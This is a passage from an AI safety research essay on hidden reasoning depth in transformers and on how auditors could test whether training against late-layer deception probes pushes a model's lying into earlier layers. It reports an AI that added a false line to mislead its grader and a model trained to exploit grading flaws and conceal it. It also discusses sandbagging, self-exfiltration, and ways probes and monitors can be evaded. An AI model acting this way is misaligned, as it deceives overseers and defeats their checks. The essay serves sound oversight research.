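They also exclude any node that training signals pass *through* on their way back from later layers. Such signals change the node's contents to help those later layers, regardless of what a person would take the contents to mean. Ordinary training sends signals back through every layer, so a labelled stage in the middle of a network would normally fail the test, however good its labels looked. Training the later layers only on correct labels, as Koh and colleagues did with the first concept bottlenecks,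 would satisfy this rule, though the units still wouldn't be text.

The new definition also counts steps differently. It allows any operation on two 32-bit values as a single step, which lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $S$ is the length of the text. With 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and 32,768 tokens, this gives 1,976, close to the detailed count. The two definitions produce such different numbers that only ratios between models counted in the same way mean much. Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did this work, wants AI companies to publish policies on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the baseline measure.

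### One model, two very different depths

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, shows how much the choice of readable nodes can matter. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and one extra vector per position. Each vector is the probability-weighted average of the embeddings of all the tokens the model is considering. People can read the tokens, but it isn't obvious that they can read the vectors.

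Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated an upper bound on the depth with the blends treated as unreadable and then as readable. If the blends are unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 rounds and the bound is 608,016. The corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time, has a bound of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's is 28.6 times as large. If the blends are readable, the path ends after one round and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Engels and colleagues say this reduces the larger bound to about a third, which would still be nine or ten times Gemma 4's.

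To find out which figure is more realistic, the researchers limited what the blends could carry. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and removed information about which of those were more likely. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 user prompts. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were close in meaning.

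The blends therefore seem to be mostly guesses at the text. But in one case, the model wrote a sequence of numbers in which it had to replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it. That step was visible between rounds but not in the final text.

Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because pretraining didn't give the blends a human meaning. They also doubt that tools for reading internal states will work as well on larger models. Engels and colleagues partly share this concern, and warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make such states much harder to read. For auditing the finished model, the test used by Engels and colleagues is more informative than a rule about its origins. That stricter rule makes more sense for a developer choosing an architecture that will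 undergo much more training.

Comparisons between ordinary designs can also be misleading. The Gemma 4 model in this comparison is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its bound is well above the 13,750 that Engels and colleagues report for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. Both figures are only upper bounds from an automatic calculator, so part of the gap may reflect how loose they are.

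### Applying the measure to 32 layers

If each layer counts as one step, a 32-layer transformer that writes ordinary text has a longest opaque run of 32 steps when no point inside the network is readable. If people can fully read everything from the input of layer 25 upward, layers 1 to 24 remain opaque, so the longest run falls by only a quarter. A single complete bottleneck after layer 16 would halve the longest run by splitting the network into two runs of 16.

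If there are complete bottlenecks after layers $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the longest run is

$$D = \max_i\,(b_{i+1} - b_i), \qquad b_0 = 0,\quad b_{k+1} = 32$$

| What people can read inside the network | Longest opaque run |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 layers |
| Everything from the input of layer 25 upward | 24 layers |
| The whole residual stream after layer 16 | 16 layers |
| The whole residual stream after layers 8, 16 and 24 | 8 layers |
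| Most of the residual stream after layer 16 | 32 layers |
| The score of a deception probe at layers 25 to 32 | 32 layers |

The spacing of the readable points matters more than their number. Steerling-8B's concept module comes after layer 32, so even a perfect version, with no unknown concepts or residual, would leave all 32 layers opaque, with no readable point between them.

#### Why the bottleneck has to be complete

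Opaque serial depth depends on the longest unreadable path, so one gap in the bottleneck is enough to undo its benefit. Suppose the bottleneck makes 4,000 of the stream's 4,096 channels (about 98%) readable. Layer 16 can write an intermediate result into the other 96, and layer 17 can continue from there, so the opaque run is 32 layers again.

The bottleneck also has to cover every token position. Otherwise, attention in layer 17 could fetch an unreadable result from an earlier token. Each readable channel also has to carry only the meaning people think it has, because any extra information it leaks could pass through the bottleneck unread.

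A training loss on some activations doesn't meet these conditions. It changes the model's weights but leaves all the connections in place, and it doesn't constrain the activations it doesn't measure. The experiment that trained Qwen3-14B against deception probes at layers 20 to 35 therefore left all 40 layers as one opaque run.

The DiffusionGemma test suggests how a developer could support a stronger claim. The developer could translate the entire stream at layer 16 into a readable form, translate it back, and run the upper layers on the result alone. If the model still worked as well, and people could correctly interpret the readable form, it would be fair to count layer 16 as a readable point. The translation would have to run whenever the model did, because otherwise the original stream could still carry information missing from the readable form.

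Even then, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, reading an intermediate state isn't the same as understanding the algorithm that produced it.

#### A limit on what could happen

A model with a run of 24 opaque layers may perform fewer than 24 steps of hidden reasoning in them, because many models make little use of the second half of their layers and some steps have nothing to do with reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalisation of 16 numbers at a time has no learned weights, but it adds about 12,200 steps to the depth that Sheffield and colleagues calculated. They treat this as a flaw in their definition.

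The measure also doesn't count how much a model computes in parallel. A shallow network can compare many possible answers at once, as long as no comparison depends on the result of another. So a late constraint limits the number of dependent steps in a hidden decision, but not how much information goes into it.

The bound is most useful for showing which computations can't relocate. In the 32-layer network, a decision that needs 28 layers in sequence can't fit below layer 25. Part of it would have to happen in readable layers or pass through the model's written text, or the model would have to find a shorter method. A decision that needs five layers would fit easily. The reversal of true and false answers in Llama-2-70b-chat seems to happen by layer 23 of 80, so a simple lie probably needs much less depth than a late constraint leaves free.

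### Multi-step reasoning without written working

Recent models can do more in a single forward pass than the older open models that most of this evidence comes from. In a September 2026 LessWrong post, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on questions that chain several facts. The models had to answer immediately, and they used no reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's interface.

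One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor had given his name to an airport, and each version identified the city it serves less directly:

| How the question identified the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on a named river | 70% | 0% |
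| The same, but with the river identified by another city on it | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with that other city identified as a scientist's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four versions have the same answer, so Astra's falling accuracy suggests that it was working through the extra steps and not just recalling the final word. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 24 prompts and 20 to 50 attempts at each. The four versions share most of their facts, so they are closer to one test than four. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, and Subramani made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training.

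The evidence from harder problems is similar. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning.

#### Is the extra ability due to looping?

Astra uses *recurrent depth* (Fortune, 2026). A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Running 16 layers twice gives the same depth as 32 separate layers. One expert told Fortune that OpenAI's use of the method was "potentially reckless". The expert noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

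In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a different reason for the growth in unwritten reasoning, which is that better pretraining makes models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". According to Sheffield and colleagues, he has also said that Astra's computation graph is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. They think Astra's graph could still be two or three times as deep as those of OpenAI's models just before it.

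Subramani finds the pretraining explanation incomplete and suspects that looping helps in a way the depth figure doesn't capture. In an ordinary model, the layer that stores a fact may have already run by the time the calculation needs it. A looped model runs the layer again, so it can look the fact up on a later pass. This is plausible, and it resembles the reason that shared weights should make relocation easier. But Astra and Sol presumably differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of looping from that of better training.

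Looping also makes it less clear which layers count as late, because layer 3 on the second pass runs after layer 16 on the first. Suppose a model runs its 16 layers twice and people can read layers 13 to 16. The longest opaque run is 12 layers if they can read those layers on both passes, but 28 if they can read them only on the final pass. Sheffield and colleagues describe a riskier variant in which early passes on one token can use the results of late passes on previous tokens, so the opaque depth can keep growing as the text gets longer.

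None of this shows how many steps a harmful decision needs. Subramani guesses that a model could deliberately underperform on a test in zero to three steps, but would need many more to do so undetectably or to copy itself out of a company's servers. If that's right, the free layers below a late constraint could easily hold the decision to underperform, but a long plan would probably still need written reasoning.

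### Training models to stop early

Making layers readable shortens the opaque run, and so does using fewer layers. *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning* (Pavlova, Koroliuk et al., 2026) trains models to end a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. An earlier post about the project, *Architectures for increased externalisation of reasoning*, explains that stopping early should leave less hidden computation on easy tokens. A model could otherwise use that computation to prepare for later tokens without writing anything down.

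Pavlova and colleagues added an exit point after every fifth layer. At each one, a small classifier calculates the probability of stopping. If the model stops, its residual stream goes straight to the output matrix, and later tokens can read only that frozen stream from the layers it skipped. The researchers first trained the model to stop where the full model's prediction had nearly settled. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

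$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot (\text{average exit layer}) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards correct answers, $\lambda$ sets the pressure to stop early, and the last term discourages drift from the original model.

The effect on depth was small. On questions about what characters in a story believe, Qwen3-4B went from using 98% of its layers per token to about 95% (about 30 layers in a 32-layer network), although some runs reached 90%. The reduction came mostly from dropping the last layer, but the model skipped more layers on easy tokens such as the second half of "walkie-talkie". Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55 and 60%, probably because reinforcement learning also trained the model on the task.

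This training lowers the average depth but not the maximum, because the model can still run every layer on difficult tokens. The computation that determines whether it lies might well occur on one of those tokens. A fixed cap on depth would certainly lower the opaque serial depth, but the layer-pruning experiments suggest that it could seriously damage reasoning.

The reward also creates a pressure similar to that of a late transparency constraint, because it penalises the use of late layers but not early ones. A model can respond by writing more of its reasoning as text, as Pavlova and colleagues hope, or by doing the same hidden reasoning in earlier layers. The reward doesn't distinguish between these responses, and the researchers left it to future work to test whether the written reasoning is faithful. Patching the same prompts in the original Qwen3-4B and the trained version would show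 whether any step happens earlier after training, though the change in depth is small, so there may be little to find.

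## How an auditor would test for moved computation

The free layers below a late constraint have enough capacity to compute a simple decision, but only an experiment can show whether one moves there. Probes, activation patching, and models with planted secrets already give researchers most of what they need to run that experiment. Each of these tools can falsely suggest that computation has moved, so the test needs several comparisons.

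### Training the matched models

The auditor starts with a model that lies in a situation the auditor can reproduce, and makes two copies of the model. Both copies train on the same data in the same order, but only one has the late-layer constraint. The auditor needs the other copy, the twin, for comparison because ordinary training can break an old deception detector even without the constraint.

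Training must also keep rewarding both copies for lying. Otherwise the constrained copy can stop lying, which leaves the auditor no computation to look for. The constraint's training signal should also pass through the activations, because a policy-gradient penalty doesn't directly push the model to change how it computes an answer that stays the same.

A third copy would strengthen the comparison. It would get a penalty of the same strength at the same layers, but for something irrelevant, such as whether the text is about sport. Any penalty disturbs the layers it acts on, and this copy would show how much of the change comes from that disturbance alone.

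The auditor then repeats everything with several random seeds. If a decision occurs at average depths of 4.6, 5.0 and 5.4 layers in three twins, and at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5 in their constrained partners, the constraint is the likely cause of the difference. If the twins ranged from 3 to 7, a difference of 1.7 layers in one pair would be very weak evidence of an effect. Using several seeds matters most when the constraint applies from the start of pretraining, because those models can't share a trained starting point.

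### Probing every layer, with control tasks

Next, the auditor trains a fresh linear probe for lying at every layer of every model. A high score doesn't prove that training taught the network anything about lying, because a probe can also score well on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% using layers with random weights.

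Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, treat a probe's results as depending on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given. To measure that ability, they introduced *control tasks*, which a probe should be able to solve only through its own learning.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple example. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb without reading anything about the word's role in the sentence. The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the text to match. A new probe then tries to learn these meaningless labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

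$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. One with 85% and 55% has a selectivity of 30 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

This is especially useful when the auditor suspects re-encoding. A more flexible probe may find a signal that a linear one misses, but it can also memorise more. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

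#### Control tasks for lies

A probe for lies is more likely to rely on the prompt than on the vocabulary. If most of the lies come from a few prompt templates, the probe can detect the templates instead of the lying. The auditor could give each template one random label and train a control probe on those labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a very similar control. Its probes had to separate internal states that worked when patched into another run from states that failed. States from early in a chain of reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe could separate them without help from position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled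 control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The equivalent control in an audit would shuffle the labels "lie" and "honest" among answers to the same template. A probe that is more accurate on the real labels than on the shuffled ones has detected something beyond the template.

Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one kind of probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The explanation was that the model can contribute to accuracy even when the labels are random. If a layer records which word it is processing, a probe can use that record to look up the random label.

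Early layers probably keep more of the exact wording than later ones, so selectivity could vary with depth for reasons unrelated to lying. Comparing layer 3 of the constrained model with layer 3 of its twin is therefore safer than comparing layers 3 and 7 of one model.

### Measuring each layer's effect

Probes show where a model's lie is readable. To find out which layers produce it, the auditor needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user can check the answer, so that the model lies on one and tells the truth on the other. One layer at a time, the auditor patches the layer's own contribution, $f_\ell$, from the honest run into the lying run and lets the later layers recalculate. The layer's effect is the resulting fall in the probability of a lie:

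$$e_\ell = P(\text{lie}) - P(\text{lie} \mid f_\ell \text{ replaced})$$

#### The centre of depth

The *centre of depth* summarises these effects in one number. It is the average layer number, weighted by causal effect:

$$C = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

It has the same form as the depth score of Csordás and colleagues, but it uses effects on one behaviour. Suppose an eight-layer model has a constraint on layers 5 to 8, and patching gives these invented results:

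| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the twin | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Effect in the constrained model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each model's effects add up to 1, so its centre is the weighted sum: $0.3 + 0.8 + 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 5.0$ for the twin and $0.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.3$ for the constrained model. The constrained layers account for 70% of the effect in the twin and 10% in the constrained model.

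In real models the effects don't have to add up to 1. If producing a lie depends on three layers in sequence, replacing any one of them might prevent it, so each could have an effect close to 1.

#### How the average can mislead

A lower centre doesn't always mean that computation moved. Suppose the constraint eliminates the late layers' effects and leaves the early ones unchanged, at 0.1 for layer 3 and 0.2 for layer 4. The centre falls from 5.0 to 3.7 even though no early layer's effect has increased. The total effect distinguishes this case from relocation, because it drops from 1.0 to 0.3. To conclude that computation moved, the auditor needs to see an early layer's effect increase.

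The centre can also understate a move, because it averages over every step that leads to the lie. Suppose layer 1 reads the relevant fact, layer 6 computes the decision and layer 7 writes the answer, each with an effect of 1. The centre is then 4.7. If the decision moves four layers earlier, to layer 2, the centre falls to 3.3, a shift of only 1.3 layers.

Some layers may also counteract the lie, which makes their effects negative. With an effect of 0.5 at layer 3 and −0.4 at layer 7, the formula puts the centre at layer −13. The auditor should calculate positive and negative effects separately and check the whole profile before trusting the centre.

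### Telling the outcomes apart

In the eight-layer example, the three outcomes would look roughly like this:

| Outcome | Does the model still lie? | Total effect | Centre of depth | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No | Near 0 | Not meaningful | No sign of a decision to lie, though lies in other people's text may still be readable |
| Re-encoding | Yes | About 1.0 | About 5.0 | Weaker at layers 5 to 8, or successful only along new directions |
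| Relocation | Yes | About 1.0 | About 3.3 | Decision readable at earlier layers than in the twin |

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If the probes succeed at earlier layers but the patching profile stays the same, the early layers have become easier to read but have no more effect on the decision than before. If the patching profile shifts to earlier layers but the probe results don't change, the early layers may encode the decision in a form the probes miss, or the probes may already have been able to read it there.

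Results are harder to interpret when only some of the lying is removed. Suppose the twin lies on 90% of the prompts and the constrained model on 30%. The auditor can measure effects only where a model lies, and the surviving lies may be the simplest ones, which early layers handled from the start. The twin might have a centre of 5.0 across all its lies but 3.5 on the third of them that survive in the constrained model. The comparison should therefore use only prompts on which both models lie.

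The constrained model might also have learned a different way to lie. It might stop considering whether the user can check the answer and instead lie whenever a question mentions money, which takes fewer steps. The earlier centre would then be real, but a new computation would have replaced the original. To look for this, the auditor can vary one fact at a time and see whether the two models respond to the same facts.

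Even if a model appears to have stopped lying, it may still lie on prompts the auditor didn't test, and no measurement of depth can rule that out.

### Moving the constraint

If the constraint causes the move, changing its position should change where the computation goes. The auditor could extend the constraint from layers 5–8 to layers 4–8, and then to layers 3–8. If the decision moves to just below the constrained layers each time, that would be strong evidence of relocation. Eventually too few free layers should remain, and the model would have to stop lying, re-encode the decision or get worse at the task.

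The auditor should also constrain only the early layers. If computation relocates, its centre should then move up, towards later layers. If the centre moves down no matter which layers are constrained, the cause is probably something that all the constrained runs share, such as the extra loss interfering with learning.

The result could well depend on the direction of the move, because a decision still has all its inputs if it moves to a later layer but may lack some if it moves to an earlier one. A model would fit this reasoning if it moved decisions to later layers when early layers were constrained, but re-encoded them when late layers were constrained.

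### Can a tool describe the layers in words?

Probes and patching both require the auditor to guess what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that doesn't, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, one language model turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{h}$. They report the fraction of variance explained:

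$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so always guessing $\bar{h}$ scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

NLA descriptions can reveal what a model's written output leaves out. During tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, which the model's written output did not mention.

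NLA explanations also contain invented details. They are more reliable about themes than about specifics, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more reliable. The explanation for a passage about Korean royal records included a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so the rate of invention in claims about the model's thinking is unknown.

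A description can also score highly while omitting what an auditor is looking for. If a decision to lie accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation, a description could leave it out and still score 0.99.

#### The choice of layer

Each NLA reads a single layer, so it can miss what an NLA at another depth would show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs on a model that Marks and colleagues had trained in 2025 to exploit supposed flaws in its grading system and to conceal this. An NLA from just before the model's midpoint described the behaviour in those terms. NLAs from two-thirds of the way up described individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

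The motive is readable in early layers and missing in later ones, which looks a lot like relocation. But the study reports no transparency constraint on the late layers during that model's training.

Depth also affected whether the researchers could change the model's behaviour. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in an NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme, then turned the edit into a change in the activations. Adding this change to the stream altered the rhyme about half the time, but replacing the activation outright had no effect. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement worked consistently at the layer where earlier research located the planning. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the auditor chose the wrong layer.

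Training an NLA for one layer of Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors. At that rate, covering all 62 layers would take about three months, and the matched test needs several models. Sharing an NLA between twins might reduce the compute needed, since NLAs seem to transfer between versions of a model, but nobody has studied this carefully. A shared NLA might also fail on the constrained model for the same reason as an old probe. It seems more sensible to use NLAs at a few depths to form hypotheses and then test them with patching.

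#### Describing what a stack of layers does

An NLA describes what an activation contains, not how the layers produced it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao tried to address this limitation with a *natural language transcoder*, which works like an NLA but describes and rebuilds the *change* in the residual stream between two layers.

Transcoders that each span several layers are, in principle, closer to what the auditor needs. In an eight-layer network, one transcoder for layers 1 to 4 and another for layers 5 to 8 could indicate which half computes the decision to lie. But Hao's first experiment covered all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B at once, so it couldn't show where in the network a computation happened.

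The transcoder's FVE rose from 0.119 to 0.503 during reinforcement learning. Hao then checked 100 of its descriptions to see whether the predicted continuation was plausible and whether the description correctly identified which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. Only 20 passed both checks, and 24 failed both. The transcoder often recovered coarse information, such as that a date or noun was coming, but not the specific date or noun.

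Plausible descriptions weren't more accurate either. Of the 48 with a plausible continuation, 20 (42%) were right about the tokens, compared with 28 of the other 52 (54%). The sample is too small to draw conclusions from the gap, but an auditor couldn't judge these descriptions by how sensible they sounded. Descriptions like "the early layers prepare a noun" also wouldn't yet help anyone find a lie. A larger model may do better, and Hao plans to try one with seven billion parameters.

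### Practising on planted objectives

Auditors can check their methods on models whose hidden objectives someone else already knows. The model from Marks and colleagues is the best-known case. Its training included documents about an invented study that listed 52 biases in the systems that grade language models. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide this. Three of four human teams uncovered the objective.

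Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to the training data was crucial in that work. Their own auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find the root cause without the data when it had an NLA and could talk to the model. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The NLA needed the model's weights and activations, though, because the researchers had started its training from a copy of the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), teams limited to prompting the models and reading their answers couldn't identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

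Tests on one or two models can't show which kinds of access help in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to admit. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

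| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus control over how the model's text begins or which role it writes | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same controls, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The method in the last row requires access to the model's internals, and it performed worst. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads. Other internal tools helped in some cases. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across the internal tools. For models with the stronger training against confessing, the internal tools slightly lowered average success.

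This doesn't show that outside auditors can do without the weights. The agent was a small model, and it often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features for programming-contest problems, but the agent didn't guess that the model was hardcoding answers to tests. The benchmark also tests whether the agent can identify *what* a model is hiding. An auditor testing for relocation already knows that and needs to find *where* the model computes it, which prompts alone can't reveal.

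#### A benchmark for depth

None of these audits had a known answer about depth, but the AuditBench models could help provide one. Their hidden behaviours include giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, so two prompts that differ only in the user's stated employer would make a natural pair for patching.

Sheshadri and colleagues also released AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, which other researchers trained against deception probes at layers 20 to 35. An auditor could apply the same probe penalty to a copy of each AuditBench model while still rewarding the hidden behaviour, then compare its depth profile with that of an unpenalised copy.

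Researchers could plant a behaviour at a known depth by training only layers 25 to 35 and freezing the rest. The behaviour would then depend on changes in those layers, although they might still use computations that already existed in earlier layers. If the auditor's method placed the centre of the behaviour's computation at layer 8, the researchers would have reason to distrust the method, or at least to look for an existing computation that the behaviour uses.

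These models may be easier to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a goal that develops over a long training run might be more spread out.

### Where the test could fail

Self-repair can hide a layer's effect, and it can also make computation appear to move when it hasn't. Suppose layers 3 and 6 each contribute 0.4 to a lie, so the true centre is 4.5. If later layers make up for half the damage whenever the auditor patches layer 3, its measured effect is only 0.2 and the centre appears to be 5.0. Now suppose the constraint stops the later layers from compensating. The auditor measures 4.5 in the constrained model and 5.0 in the twin, and wrongly concludes that the computation moved earlier. Patching layers in pairs as well as one at a time would help reveal this error.

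A probe can miss an encoding that nobody expected, and training against probes might encourage such encodings. Patching is less vulnerable because it swaps a layer's entire contribution, however the information is encoded. If patching layer 3 stops the lie while every probe at layer 3 fails, the auditor has good reason to suspect an unfamiliar encoding. But patching depends on a pair of prompts, one that triggers the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the auditor can't build that pair for a hidden goal whose trigger is unknown.

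The most common problem for an outside auditor may be the lack of a twin, a matching model trained without the constraint. A checkpoint from just before the constraint was added is the best substitute, though it can't separate the constraint's effects from those of other training in the same period. The auditor could also switch the constraint off and continue training. If the late layers regained their effect, that would suggest the constraint had been suppressing it. If they didn't, the auditor would learn little, because further training wouldn't necessarily move a decision back if it already worked well in layer 3.

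### What access do outside auditors have?

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without some of its safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. This access is enough to study behaviour, but patching also requires access to the model's activations.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members can use nearly the same tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). That doesn't establish whether they can run experiments on weights and training checkpoints. The evaluators could share their main conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration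 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), their access depends on what each assessment needs and can include model checkpoints, source code and training data. Apollo receives selected training checkpoints. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though this may only mean generating text with them. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

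These arrangements give auditors less access than employees have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, which it calls "not comparable" to employee-level access. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

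An outside team could run much of the test with checkpoints from before and after a constraint was applied, and permission to read and patch their activations. A true twin, trained the same way but without the constraint, is a bigger request because the company would have to pay for a second training run just for comparison. For a frontier model, that probably means testing the constraint on smaller models first.
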